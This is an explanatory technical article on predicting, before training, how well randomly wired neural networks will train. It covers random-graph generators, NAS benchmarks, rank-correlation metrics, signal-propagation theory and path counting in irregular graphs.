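# Predicting from its initial state whether a randomly wired neural network will train well

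## Randomly wired networks and the prediction problem

Training-free prediction is the attempt to judge from an untrained neural network how well it will perform once trained. An untrained network already has an architecture, which is the plan of its operations and their connections, and randomly generated starting weights. Researchers can measure both with about as much computation as it takes to pass a few images through the network. Training takes far more computation. For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) used over 100 years of computing time on Google's machine-learning chips to train small image classifiers, so that other researchers could look up the results.

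Most of the demand for such predictions comes from neural architecture search (NAS), the automated search for a good architecture among many candidates. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, define the task as finding, within a fixed budget, the architecture with the highest accuracy on held-out data after training. Fully training every candidate quickly uses up the budget, so a number that could be used to rank the candidates beforehand would be very useful.

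Prediction is harder to reason about when the wiring is irregular, because a signal reaches the output along many routes of different lengths instead of passing through a clear sequence of layers.

### A network as a graph

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a diagram of nodes and one-way connections with no loops. Data enters at one node, moves along the connections and leaves at another. Write $x_i$ for the output of node $i$. A node $j$ collects the outputs of all the nodes that point to it, adds them up with some weighting, and transforms the sum:

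$$x_j = f_j\Big(\sum_{i \to j} a_{ij}\, x_i \,;\, W_j\Big)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$, $W_j$ holds the node's own weights, and $f_j$ is an operation such as a convolution, which slides a small filter across an image. Some designs put the operations on the connections instead, so the nodes only add their inputs. White and colleagues describe both conventions. The difference matters when comparing papers, because "removing a connection" removes only a data path when the operations are on the nodes, but can remove a convolution when they are on the connections.

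Initialisation gives every weight a random starting value. A forward pass then computes each node in order until the output node produces a prediction, and the loss measures how wrong that prediction is. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to all the weights. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small step against it. The computation works backwards through the graph, and the derivative for each weight is a sum over every path from that weight to the output. The wiring fixes these paths before training starts. In a plain chain each weight has one path, but in an irregular DAG some weights have thousands and others have a single long one.

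### Drawing the wiring at random

The standard construction comes from Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*. They generated the wiring with three textbook models of random graphs to find out how much of the success of hand-designed networks depended on careful wiring.

The Erdős-Rényi model, ER(P), connects each pair of nodes with probability P, independently of all other pairs. The Barabási-Albert model, BA(M), starts with M unconnected nodes and adds the rest one at a time. Each new node is linked to M existing nodes, and nodes that already have many links are more likely to be chosen, so a few become hubs. The Watts-Strogatz model, WS(K, P), places the nodes in a ring and links each to its K/2 nearest neighbours on each side. It then goes round the ring and, with probability P, moves the far end of each link to a randomly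 chosen node. The result is mostly local wiring with some long shortcuts.

These models differ in density as well as shape. Xie and colleagues used 32 nodes per graph. At that size, WS(4, 0.75) has exactly 64 connections, ER(0.2) has about 99 on average, and BA(5) has 135. BA(1) is a tree with only 31 connections, so exactly one route joins any two nodes.

All three models produce undirected graphs, but a network needs directed connections. Xie and colleagues therefore number the nodes and point every connection from the lower number to the higher, which prevents loops. They number ER nodes randomly, BA nodes in order of arrival and WS nodes clockwise. This numbering is a design choice, and a different numbering of the same graph would give a different network. An extra input node then feeds every node that has no incoming connection, and an extra output node averages the outputs of every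 node that has no outgoing one. Each such graph forms one stage of the network. Three or four stages follow each other, with the image shrinking and the number of channels (parallel feature maps) growing along the way.

Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, with learnable weights that a sigmoid function keeps positive. It then sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function), applies a convolution, and finishes with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. The ReLU comes before the convolution so that the sums can contain negative as well as positive values, which stops them from growing too large at nodes with many inputs. Connections add almost no computation, so the arithmetic per image varies by only about 2% between random networks, and size explains little of the difference in their accuracy.

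### How little the random draws differ

In the 2019 experiments, WS(4, 0.75) networks with a small computing budget reached a mean accuracy of 74.7% (standard deviation 0.25 over five draws) on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. This was level with most networks of the time that were designed by hand or found by automated search. At a budget comparable to that of ResNet-50, a widely used hand-designed network, they reached 79.0% ± 0.17, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50. At the budget of the larger ResNet-101, they reached 80.1% ± 0.19, compared with 78.8% for ResNet-101.

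For prediction, the spread in accuracy between random networks matters more than the mean. Xie and colleagues report that all of their random networks converged, and that nearly every generator setting gave a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points across its five sampled networks. Retraining the same ResNet-50 several times typically gives 0.1 to 0.2, so a good part of the spread between wirings may come from randomness in training. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points across networks and 0.15 from retraining alone, then roughly a quarter of the variance is noise, and even a perfect predictor of each network's true average would correlate at only about 0.87 with the accuracy of single runs. If both figures are 0.2, training noise explains all of the variance and there are no differences between wirings to predict.

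The gaps between generators are larger. In the shorter training runs that Xie and colleagues used for comparison, BA(1) averaged 70.7% and WS(4, 0.75) averaged 73.8%. A score could therefore look good on a mixed collection by separating trees from denser graphs, and still be useless for choosing among networks from one generator.

In *Analyzing Neural Networks Based on Random Graphs*, Janik and Nowak (2020) tested a much larger collection of 1,020 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with parameter counts held roughly equal. They classed networks with at least 93.25% accuracy as the best and those below 92% as the worst, so the two thresholds were only 1.25 percentage points apart. They compared 54 properties of the graphs with accuracy and found that no classical graph measure singled out the best networks. The worst were easier to identify because they tended to be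 sparse graphs with long chains of operations, and a pure chain did worst of all.

Janik and Nowak built a criterion that favours good networks. It selects graphs that are elongated when drawn in the plane and whose halves are not joined by only a single connection. Among the top 50 networks, 68% meet it, compared with 17% of the rest. This is decent evidence that wiring alone carries some information about how well a network will perform, though they set the elongation threshold by eye on the same data. Their nodes also contain a shortcut around the convolution, which helps gradients flow regardless of the wiring. Without these shortcuts, the performance gap between good and bad wirings might be larger.

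Later work has reused the construction without changing this picture much. Elumalai, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2025), in *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks*, trained ten draws from each of the three models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and got mean accuracies of 96.85% (ER), 96.85% (WS) and 96.79% (BA). The spread is again narrow, but accuracy is a poor measure here because the test set has 3,000 negative images and 100 positive ones, so answering "negative" every time would score 96.77%. The number of positive cases found is more informative, and it ranged from 83 to 92 across the thirty networks. With only 100 positive images, chance alone moves that count by about three. *CogniSNN* (2025) applies random-graph wiring to spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses.

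### Three things "trains well" can mean

**Training starts at all** if the loss falls from its initial value instead of staying flat or diverging. All of Xie and colleagues' networks meet this criterion, so it doesn't distinguish between them. In *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, however, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) had to discard networks from the NAS-Bench-101 collection that had diverged and stayed below 50% accuracy.

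In the narrow sense, trainability means that the loss on the training data falls fast. A fast early drop is weak evidence about the final result. In *NATS-Bench*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020) judged 12 passes through the data too few to rank architectures reliably, and trained them again for 90 or 200 passes.

**The final accuracy is high.** Most users care about this most, and it depends on how the network handles images it has never seen. Ying and colleagues found that most of their architectures reach 100% accuracy on the training images but still differ on the test images, where the best averages 94.32% and a cell modelled on ResNet gets 93.12%. When networks all fit the training data perfectly, a measure of how easily they fit it may be of little use for predicting how they rank in test accuracy.

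A score can therefore predict one of these outcomes and miss another. Exploding gradients at initialisation are a plausible sign that training will not start, but it is much less obvious why gradient size should distinguish a network that reaches 93.1% from one that reaches 94.3%.

Even when a network clearly fails, the cause can be hard to identify. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) reports an architecture in which every searchable connection copies its input forward unchanged. It reaches 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.37% for the best architecture. It may have too few weighted operations to represent a good classifier. But its nodes also add up the copies, so each block multiplies its input by four, which could hurt training. The final accuracy is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

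All three meanings also depend on the training recipe. These studies mostly use one learning rate and one schedule for every architecture, and Dong and Yang concede that this may put some architectures at a disadvantage. A network that trains badly under these settings might train well with a lower learning rate.

### Scoring a network and judging the score

A training-free score, also called a zero-cost proxy, is a number meant to predict from an untrained network how well it will perform after training. It is computed from the architecture, one random draw of the weights and usually a small batch of data. One example is the length of the gradient vector on one batch of images. The score varies somewhat from one draw of the weights to another, so careful users average it over several draws.

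To test a score, researchers compute it for a collection of architectures, train them all or look up existing results, and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by trained performance. They compare rankings because a score's units are arbitrary and, in a search, it is used mainly to tell which candidate is better. A score also has to beat the size baseline, a surprisingly strong ranking based only on parameter count or the number of arithmetic operations.

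Two measures of agreement between orderings dominate the literature. Take five invented networks:

| Network | Score | Rank by score | Final accuracy | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 1 | 93.0% | 3 |
| B | 7.4 | 2 | 93.4% | 1 |
| C | 6.0 | 3 | 93.2% | 2 |
| D | 3.2 | 4 | 90.5% | 4 |
| E | 1.5 | 5 | 71.0% | 5 |

Spearman's rho works from the difference $d$ between each network's two ranks. When there are no ties,

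$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The differences are −2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. With $n = 5$, this gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Kendall's tau compares networks in pairs, and five networks make ten pairs. In eight of them, the network with the higher score also has the higher accuracy; in the other two, A–B and A–C, it has the lower accuracy. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau and rho both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, but they are on different scales, so a tau of 0.6 in one paper can't be compared directly with a rho of 0.7 in another.

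The score correctly ranked D and E at the bottom, but it ranked A, the weakest of the three good networks, first. Among A, B and C, rho is −0.5 and tau is −0.33. A respectable overall correlation can come entirely from identifying the bad networks, which doesn't help someone who wants the best one.

The invented numbers exaggerate a real pattern. Dong and Yang found that even the correlation between validation accuracy and test accuracy, two measurements of the same trained networks, drops sharply among the top performers. Ranking the top networks is similarly difficult with any score.

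Training noise also limits the tau a predictor can reach. Zela and colleagues took the NAS-Bench-101 architectures, each trained three times, and ranked them by one run and then by the average of the other two. The two rankings had a tau of 0.83. A model fitted to the single runs of many architectures did slightly better, at 0.87, because it smoothed out the noise. A tau of 1 is therefore unattainable on this kind of data. Zela and colleagues also use a version of tau that first rounds predicted accuracies to 0.1%, so that meaningless swaps in rank don't count.

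### The benchmarks

Testing a score requires a large collection of trained networks, and most of the evidence comes from a handful of public collections. None of them consists of graphs like those of Xie and colleagues. Most vary a small DAG called a cell and stack copies of it in a fixed frame, so any randomness in the wiring is local and repeats throughout the network.

NAS-Bench-101 contains about 423,000 cells trained on CIFAR-10, covering every distinct cell with at most seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation. Both the wiring and the operations vary freely within those limits, and a random sample from it is closer to random wiring than a sample from any of the other benchmarks.

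Each cell in NAS-Bench-201 has four nodes joined by all six possible connections. Each connection carries one of five operations, which gives 15,625 cells, all trained on three image datasets. One operation deletes the connection, so the wiring varies, but only among the subgraphs of a very small graph.

The NATS-Bench size space contains 32,768 networks that all use the same cell and differ only in the number of channels in five places. None of its wiring is random, so it serves as a contrast to randomly wired networks.

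The DARTS space, named after a search method, has more than 10^18 architectures, too many to train. Zela and colleagues trained about 60,000 of them and fitted a model that predicts the accuracy of the rest. Later papers, such as *Multi-conditioned Graph Diffusion for Neural Architecture Search* (2024), call this resource NAS-Bench-301. The wiring varies, but every inner node takes exactly two inputs, so the space has no very dense nodes or simple pass-through nodes. Studies that use the fitted model correlate their scores with predicted accuracy.

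TransNAS-Bench-101 (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains each of its networks on seven vision tasks, from recognising objects to solving jigsaw puzzles. Its 4,096 cells vary much as in NAS-Bench-201, with a choice of four operations for each connection. Its other 3,256 networks do not count as randomly wired, because they vary only in depth, in where they shrink the image and in where they add channels. For these 3,256 networks, Spearman's rho between the rankings on two tasks ranges from 0.43 to 0.82. A score that uses only the architecture and its starting weights, and gives the same ranking for every task, therefore cannot match all the tasks' rankings.

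## Theory: how signal size changes from layer to layer

Signal propagation theory is simplest for plain layered networks, where each layer feeds only the next. It links successful training to preserving the size of signals and the differences between them in the forward pass, and the size of gradients in the backward pass. The calculations for irregular graphs build on this layered case.

In a layered network, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant called its bias to get its pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$, such as ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1). At initialisation, every weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, where $n$ is the unit's number of inputs (its fan-in). Every bias has variance $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing the weight variance by the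 fan-in keeps the sums from growing with the number of inputs.

### Recursions for very wide layers

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what happens to a signal when the layers are very wide. Each pre-activation is then a sum of many independent terms, so it follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Averages over a layer's units come out almost the same for every random draw of the weights. One number, the mean squared pre-activation $q^l$, therefore describes the size of the signal in layer $l$:

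$$q^{l} = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\, z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2$$

Here $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The expectation is the mean squared output of the layer below, called its activation length $M^{l-1}$, so the recursion is $q^l = \sigma_w^2 M^{l-1} + \sigma_b^2$. With tanh, $q$ settles at a fixed value $q^*$ whatever the size of the input, often within four layers. Simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer follow the predicted curve closely.

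Since every input ends up with the same size, size can't tell two images apart in a deep tanh network. Their correlation $c$ can, and it follows a recursion of its own:

$$c^{l} = \frac{1}{q^*}\Big(\sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u_1)\,\phi(u_2)\big] + \sigma_b^2\Big)$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are Gaussians with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c^{l-1}$. They stand for the pre-activations that the two inputs cause at the same unit. Two identical inputs always stay identical, so $c = 1$ is a fixed point. What matters is whether two nearly identical inputs move closer together or further apart, and this depends on the slope of the recursion at $c = 1$:

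$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\, z)^2\big]$$

A layer multiplies a small difference between two signals by the slope of $\phi$ at each unit and then by a random weight matrix. On average, these two steps multiply the squared size of the difference by $\chi$.

### Order, chaos and the depth scale

If $\chi$ is below 1, small differences shrink and all inputs converge, which Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase. If $\chi$ is above 1, small differences grow until the correlation settles at a value $c^*$ below 1, which is the chaotic phase. The boundary $\chi = 1$ is often called the edge of chaos. For tanh, it is a curve that starts at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ with no biases and moves to larger weights as the biases grow. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) uses the point $\sigma_w^2 = 1.95$, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.09$ as an example.

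Both phases lose information about the input, leaving the last layer very little to separate the classes with. In a deep enough ordered network, photos of a cat and a truck produce nearly the same output. In a chaotic one, two almost identical photos of a cat end up as far apart as the photos of the cat and the truck.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how fast this happens. The gap between $c$ and its final value shrinks by a constant factor per layer, so it decays like $e^{-l/\xi}$, where $\xi$ is the depth scale. In the ordered phase the factor is $\chi$ itself, and

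$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi}$$

In the chaotic phase, the slope of the correlation recursion at $c^*$ replaces $\chi$. On the boundary, $\xi$ is infinite. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can train only if it is not much deeper than $\xi$. In their training runs, the limit was about $6\xi$, and they could not explain the factor of six.

On the boundary, where the depth scale is infinite, the difference $1 - c$ still falls for a smooth function such as tanh, but in proportion to $1/l$ instead of exponentially. Very deep networks therefore still push all pairs of inputs towards the same similarity.

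The gradient passes back through the same weights and the same slopes. Write $\delta^l$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to a pre-activation in layer $l$. For layers of equal width,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^{l})^2\big] = \chi\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^{l+1})^2\big]$$

Gradients vanish in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase and keep their size on the boundary. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass. They are actually the same weights, but the prediction still holds up well. Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in untrained networks with 240 layers of 300 units, using MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The squared gradient changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rate. The fit was worse near the boundary, which they attributed mainly to the networks'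 finite width.

With dropout, the gradient can keep a stable size even as the network loses information about its input. Dropout deletes a random selection of units at each training step, so two copies of the same image pass through slightly different networks. As a result, $c = 1$ is no longer a fixed point, and the depth scale is finite for every choice of weights. Schoenholz and colleagues report that the depth beyond which such networks fail to train follows the depth scale, not the gradient size. This suggests that a well-sized gradient isn't sufficient for training.

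To study expressivity, Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs through random networks and tracked the shape of the resulting curve. In the chaotic phase, the curve's total curvature grows exponentially with depth, so these networks compute far more complicated functions than ordered ones. But their gradients also explode, so a score that is higher for varied outputs and one that is higher for stable gradients could rank the same networks in opposite orders.

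### A ReLU network slightly off the boundary

The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A pre-activation is equally likely to be negative or positive, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi'^2] = 1/2$ and $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. If the weights have variance 1.8/fan-in, then $\chi = 0.9$, and over 50 layers the squared gradient shrinks to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of its value at the output, so the length of the gradient falls to about 7%. The depth scale is 9.5 layers. With a variance of 2.2/fan-in, $\chi$ is 1.1 and the squared gradient grows by a factor of about 117.

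How much this matters depends on the network's depth. At $\chi = 0.9$, 35% of the squared gradient remains after ten layers, which is unlikely to cause trouble, but less than a billionth remains after 200.

Schoenholz and colleagues exclude ReLU from their framework because its outputs have no upper limit, so $q$ need not converge to a fixed value. In the example with no biases, $q$ shrinks by 10% per layer. The formula for $\chi$ still applies, because ReLU's slope doesn't depend on the size of the signal (Hanin, 2018, *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*).

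Setting the weight variance to 2/fan-in makes $\chi$ exactly 1. This rule, called He initialisation, is common for ReLU networks. A bad value of $\chi$ therefore often comes from the initialisation rather than the architecture, so a score that penalises a network for it may be penalising a problem that changing one line of code would fix.

### Activation length in networks of finite width

Real layers have a limited number of units, and the averages in the recursions then fluctuate from layer to layer. Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, proved what this does to ReLU networks. They follow the activation length of layer $j$, which has $n_j$ units:

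$$M_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} \big(\text{output of unit } i\big)^2$$

They identify two ways for training to fail at the start. In failure mode 1, the mean of $M$ over random draws of the weights grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. In failure mode 2, the mean does neither, but $M$ varies enormously between the layers of one network.

Failure mode 1 depends on the weight variance. If the variance is $\kappa \cdot 2/\text{fan-in}$ and there are no biases, the mean of $M$ after $d$ layers is $\kappa^d$ times its initial value, so small errors in the variance compound quickly. In 2018, Hanin and Rolnick found that the Keras library implemented He initialisation with a Gaussian cut off at two standard deviations, without correcting for the lost variance. This leaves about 77% of the intended variance, so after 50 layers the mean of $M$ is about three millionths of its initial value.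 They note that adjusting the learning rate to the depth could compensate, but getting the variance right is simpler.

This derivation of failure mode 2 assumes Gaussian weights with variance 2/fan-in and no biases. If the previous layer has activation length $M$, the pre-activations in the current layer are independent Gaussians with variance $2M$. ReLU keeps the positive half, so the squared output of a unit has mean $\tfrac12 \cdot 2M = M$. The fourth power of a Gaussian with variance $v$ has mean $3v^2$, so the fourth power of the output has mean $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 \cdot (2M)^2 = 6M^2$. The variance of the squared output is therefore $6M^2 - M^2 = 5M^2$.

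The new activation length is the average of $n$ such squares, so its variance is $5M^2/n$. Its mean is still $M$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M_j^2 \mid M_{j-1}\big] = M_{j-1}^2\Big(1 + \frac{5}{n_j}\Big)$$

Each layer therefore multiplies the mean of $M^2$ by $1 + 5/n$. After $d$ layers,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M_d^2\big] = M_0^2 \prod_{j=1}^{d}\Big(1 + \frac{5}{n_j}\Big) \approx M_0^2 \exp\Big(5\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{1}{n_j}\Big)$$

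The approximation is good when the layers are wide. The sum in the exponent, which adds up one divided by the width of each layer, is the reciprocal-width sum. It makes a large difference at moderate depth. For 30 layers and $M_0 = 1$:

| Width of each layer | Reciprocal-width sum | Mean of $M^2$ in the last layer | Expected variance of $M$ across the 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.0 | about 5,600 | about 570 |
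| 20 | 1.5 | about 810 | about 94 |
| 100 | 0.3 | about 4.3 | about 0.5 |

The mean of $M$ is exactly 1 in all three networks, so a check for failure mode 1 would pass all of them. The last column is the quantity that defines failure mode 2, and it follows from the same recursion. Hanin and Rolnick prove that this quantity is always exponential in the reciprocal-width sum. For Gaussian weights, their theorem gives an exponent of at most 4 times the sum, but the 4 should be 5, based on the variance of $5M^2$ in their proof.

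The order of the layers doesn't affect the sum. Alternating layers of 30 and 10 units give the same sum as a constant width of 15, because 1/30 + 1/10 = 2/15. For a fixed number of layers and units, equal widths give the smallest sum. The sum stays constant as a network gets deeper only if the width grows in proportion to the depth. Hanin and Rolnick's training runs on MNIST support the prediction that the sum determines how soon learning starts.

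Signal size does fluctuate between layers, but it is less certain why this should hurt training. The gradient for a weight depends on the size of the activation that feeds it. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that if this size varies by orders of magnitude between layers, one step of gradient descent may barely change some weights while setting others to essentially random values. They also suggest that some activations may become too large or small for the computer's number format.

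For convolutions, $n$ is the number of channels multiplied by the size of the filter. A 3×3 convolution over 64 channels has $n = 576$, so the sum of $1/n$ over a hundred such layers is only 0.17. This is a rough guide because the constants in the theorem change with the filter size, but it suggests that failure mode 2 is mainly a risk for deep and very narrow networks rather than ordinary image classifiers.

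### Average networks and typical networks

A mean of 1 and a mean square of 5,600 imply that a few networks have enormous activations and most have very small ones. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) shows that in a ReLU network without biases, the logarithm of $M_d/M_0$ is approximately Gaussian with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta$, where $\beta$ is about 5 times the sum of the reciprocal widths. For 30 layers of width 100, $\beta$ is 1.5. The median network's final $M$ is then about 0.47 times its initial value, and two thirds of networks fall between 0.14 and 1.6 times.

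The result applies when depth and width grow together. The fluctuations disappear as width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, but grow without limit as depth goes to infinity at a fixed width. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) describes existing work as mainly about infinite width at fixed depth. How reliable that theory is for a given network depends on the network's ratio of depth to width.

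The gap between average and typical signal size is clearest in narrow networks. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, calculated the typical rate of shrinkage for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. With 16 units per layer, a multiplier of 0.01 and He initialisation, the logarithm of the signal's length falls by 0.088 per layer. Over 30 layers, this reduces the typical $M$ to about 0.5% of its initial value, although the mean of $M$ stays constant. At width 1,024, the logarithm falls by only 0.001 per layer.

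Kogler and colleagues propose raising the weight variance until the typical length stays constant. At width 16 this takes about 19% more variance than He initialisation, and the mean of $M$ then grows roughly 200-fold over 30 layers. So one can stabilise either the mean or the typical value, but not both. In either case, the spread of the logarithm of $M$ still grows with the square root of the depth. Kogler and colleagues prove their theorems only for the leaky ReLU and closely related functions, and expect the theorems to fail for other nonlinear functions.

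Caesar found a similar effect for the boundary between order and chaos. The logarithm of the distance between two nearby inputs follows a random walk from layer to layer, and at finite width it drifts slightly downwards even where $\chi = 1$. A typical network therefore needs larger weights to be at its true boundary. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, the boundary value of $\sigma_w^2$ shifts up by about 8 divided by the width. Simulations had shown a shift but earlier calculations had not, which Caesar attributes to the calculations averaging over many networks. Rare networks with growing distances dominate that average and move it in the opposite direction.

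The squared length of the gradient follows the same random walk. At width 64, its median 96 layers below the output is 8% of its value at the output on the boundary for infinite width, and 83% on the corrected boundary. In Caesar's training runs, however, the correction changed final accuracy by less than the noise.

When a training-free score uses squared gradients, a single random draw of the weights with huge gradients can dominate the mean over several draws. The median, or the mean of the logarithm, is a safer summary of where a typical training run would start.

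### Why skip connections suppress the fluctuations

A residual network adds the output of each module to its input instead of replacing the input. The path that carries the input past the module is a skip connection. In Hanin and Rolnick's notation, module $F_\ell$ has a scale $\eta_\ell$:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \eta_\ell\, F_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$$

The mean squared length of the signal provably grows exponentially with the sum of the modules' scales $\eta$. It stays bounded as the network gets deeper only if this sum is finite. With $\eta = 1$ for every module, the length grows exponentially with depth. With scales that shrink as $0.9^\ell$, $0.75^\ell$ or $0.5^\ell$, the sums are 9, 3 and 1, and the measured lengths level off as predicted.

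The variance of the lengths is also at most exponential in the sum of the scales. Once the scales are small enough to avoid failure mode 1, failure mode 2 therefore cannot occur either, as long as it doesn't arise inside a single module. Expanding the square shows why:

$$\|x + \eta F(x)\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2\eta\, x \cdot F(x) + \eta^2\, \|F(x)\|^2$$

All the randomness is in the last two terms, and both are multiplied by $\eta$, so a small $\eta$ reduces both the fluctuations and the growth. A hundred modules with $\eta = 0.01$ change the signal by a limited amount in total, even if each module is only a few units wide. A plain layer has no such factor, and each one replaces the whole signal with a new random one and adds a relative variance of $5/n$.

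### Gradients and normalisation layers

Hanin's paper on gradients gives a parallel result for the derivatives of a ReLU network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Like the gradient for a weight, each derivative is a sum over paths, here from one input unit to one output unit. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active, and zero otherwise. With weight variance 2/fan-in, the mean square of each derivative is one divided by the number of inputs at any depth. The mean fourth power grows exponentially with the reciprocal-width sum, the same form as for activation length, but the bounds are loose, placing the exponent between 0.5 and 18 times the sum for Gaussian weights.

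Hanin notes that if gradients vary strongly between random draws of the weights, no learning rate chosen in advance suits every draw. Strong variation within one network is worse, because no single learning rate then suits all of its weights, even if it is chosen after the weights are drawn. For the ReLU networks in the paper, both problems occur under the same condition, and they can be avoided at unlimited depth only if the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths stays finite.

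These theorems assume plain layers, while most modern networks contain normalisation. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, offer a quantity that works in both cases. A partial Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the pre-activations $h$ in layer $l$ with respect to those in an earlier layer $l_0$. Its average squared norm is

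$$\mathcal{J}^{\,l_0,\,l} = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial h_j^{l}}{\partial h_i^{l_0}}\Big)^2\bigg]$$

where $N_l$ is the width of layer $l$. In very wide networks, each additional layer multiplies this norm by a factor that plays the role of $\chi$. For a network built from many copies of the same block, the norm between two neighbouring blocks near the output is a good estimate of the factor, and a random-vector method computes it cheaply. If the blocks differ, one has to measure the norm between many pairs of layers.

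LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer, shifts and rescales the pre-activations of a layer to mean 0 and variance 1 for each input. Applied before the nonlinear function, it changes the factor to

$$\chi = \frac{\sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]}{\sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2] + \sigma_b^2}$$

For ReLU, both expectations are 1/2, so without biases $\chi$ is 1 for any weight variance, and the network with variance 1.8/fan-in no longer has a problem. With a bias variance of 0.1, $\chi$ is again 0.9 and the depth scale is again 9.5 layers.

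Skip connections reduce the remaining sensitivity. If they multiply the old signal by $\mu$ before adding it, the factor becomes $(1-\mu^2)\chi + \mu^2$. In the example with biases, $\mu = 0.9$ raises the depth scale from 9.5 to about 52 layers. At $\mu = 1$, the usual choice, the factor is 1 and the depth scale is infinite for every initialisation. Gradients can still grow with depth, but only as a power of depth. Doshi and colleagues report the same behaviour when batch normalisation replaces LayerNorm.

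Keeping the factor at 1 helps training, but if a whole family of architectures does this by design, the factor can't be used to rank them. It is still useful for finding networks that lack these protections.

### From trainability to accuracy

All of these results describe a network with random, independent weights. These assumptions no longer hold exactly after the first step of gradient descent. Hanin and Rolnick say they study only the problems that keep a network from ever doing better than chance, not those that appear later in training.

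The quantities also contain very little information about the task. $\chi$ depends on the nonlinear function and the variances of the weights and biases, and the reciprocal-width sum depends only on the widths, so neither changes if the images or their labels change.

The theory does not predict accuracy on new data. Doshi and colleagues warn that a network that trains easily may not perform well afterwards. In experiments by Schoenholz and colleagues, fully connected networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on test images they reached 98% on MNIST and only 55% on CIFAR-10. Good convolutional networks in the architecture benchmarks exceed 94% on CIFAR-10 test images.

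## Theory: how the wiring changes the signal

In a plain chain, a weight variance of 2/fan-in keeps the mean size of the signal constant. This fails in an irregular DAG because fan-in counts only the units in one incoming layer, and several layers can feed the same node. A network initialized with this variance can therefore still produce a huge output.

### Counting paths

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, study a DAG in which each connection applies ReLU and then a random linear map, and each node adds up whatever arrives:

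$$z_j = \sum_{i \to j} W_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$$

Suppose every layer has $n$ units and every weight has variance $2/n$. If an input is as likely to be $x$ as $-x$, the entries of $z_i$ are symmetric around zero, so ReLU halves its expected squared length. The linear map then doubles it, so each connection leaves the expected squared length unchanged.

At the node, the square of the sum also contains products of signals from different connections. Each product includes two independent weights with mean zero, so it averages out. This leaves

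$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_j\|^2 = \sum_{i \to j} \mathbb{E}\,\|z_i\|^2$$

The number of paths from the input to a node follows the same rule, because it is the sum of the path counts of the node's predecessors. So if the input has squared length 1, the expected squared length at any node equals its path count.

In a fully connected DAG of ten nodes, where each node feeds all later ones, the path counts are 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, doubling up to 256 at the last node. A typical signal there is about 16 times as long as the input.

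For an Erdős-Rényi graph on $n$ numbered nodes, the expected number of paths from the first node to the last is $P(1+P)^{n-2}$, because a path can visit any subset of the nodes in between and each connection on it exists with probability $P$. With 32 nodes, this gives about 47 paths at $P = 0.2$ and about 9,700 at $P = 0.4$. A BA(1) tree has only one such path. Without normalisation, differences in wiring density alone would make the output sizes of such graphs vary by several orders of magnitude.

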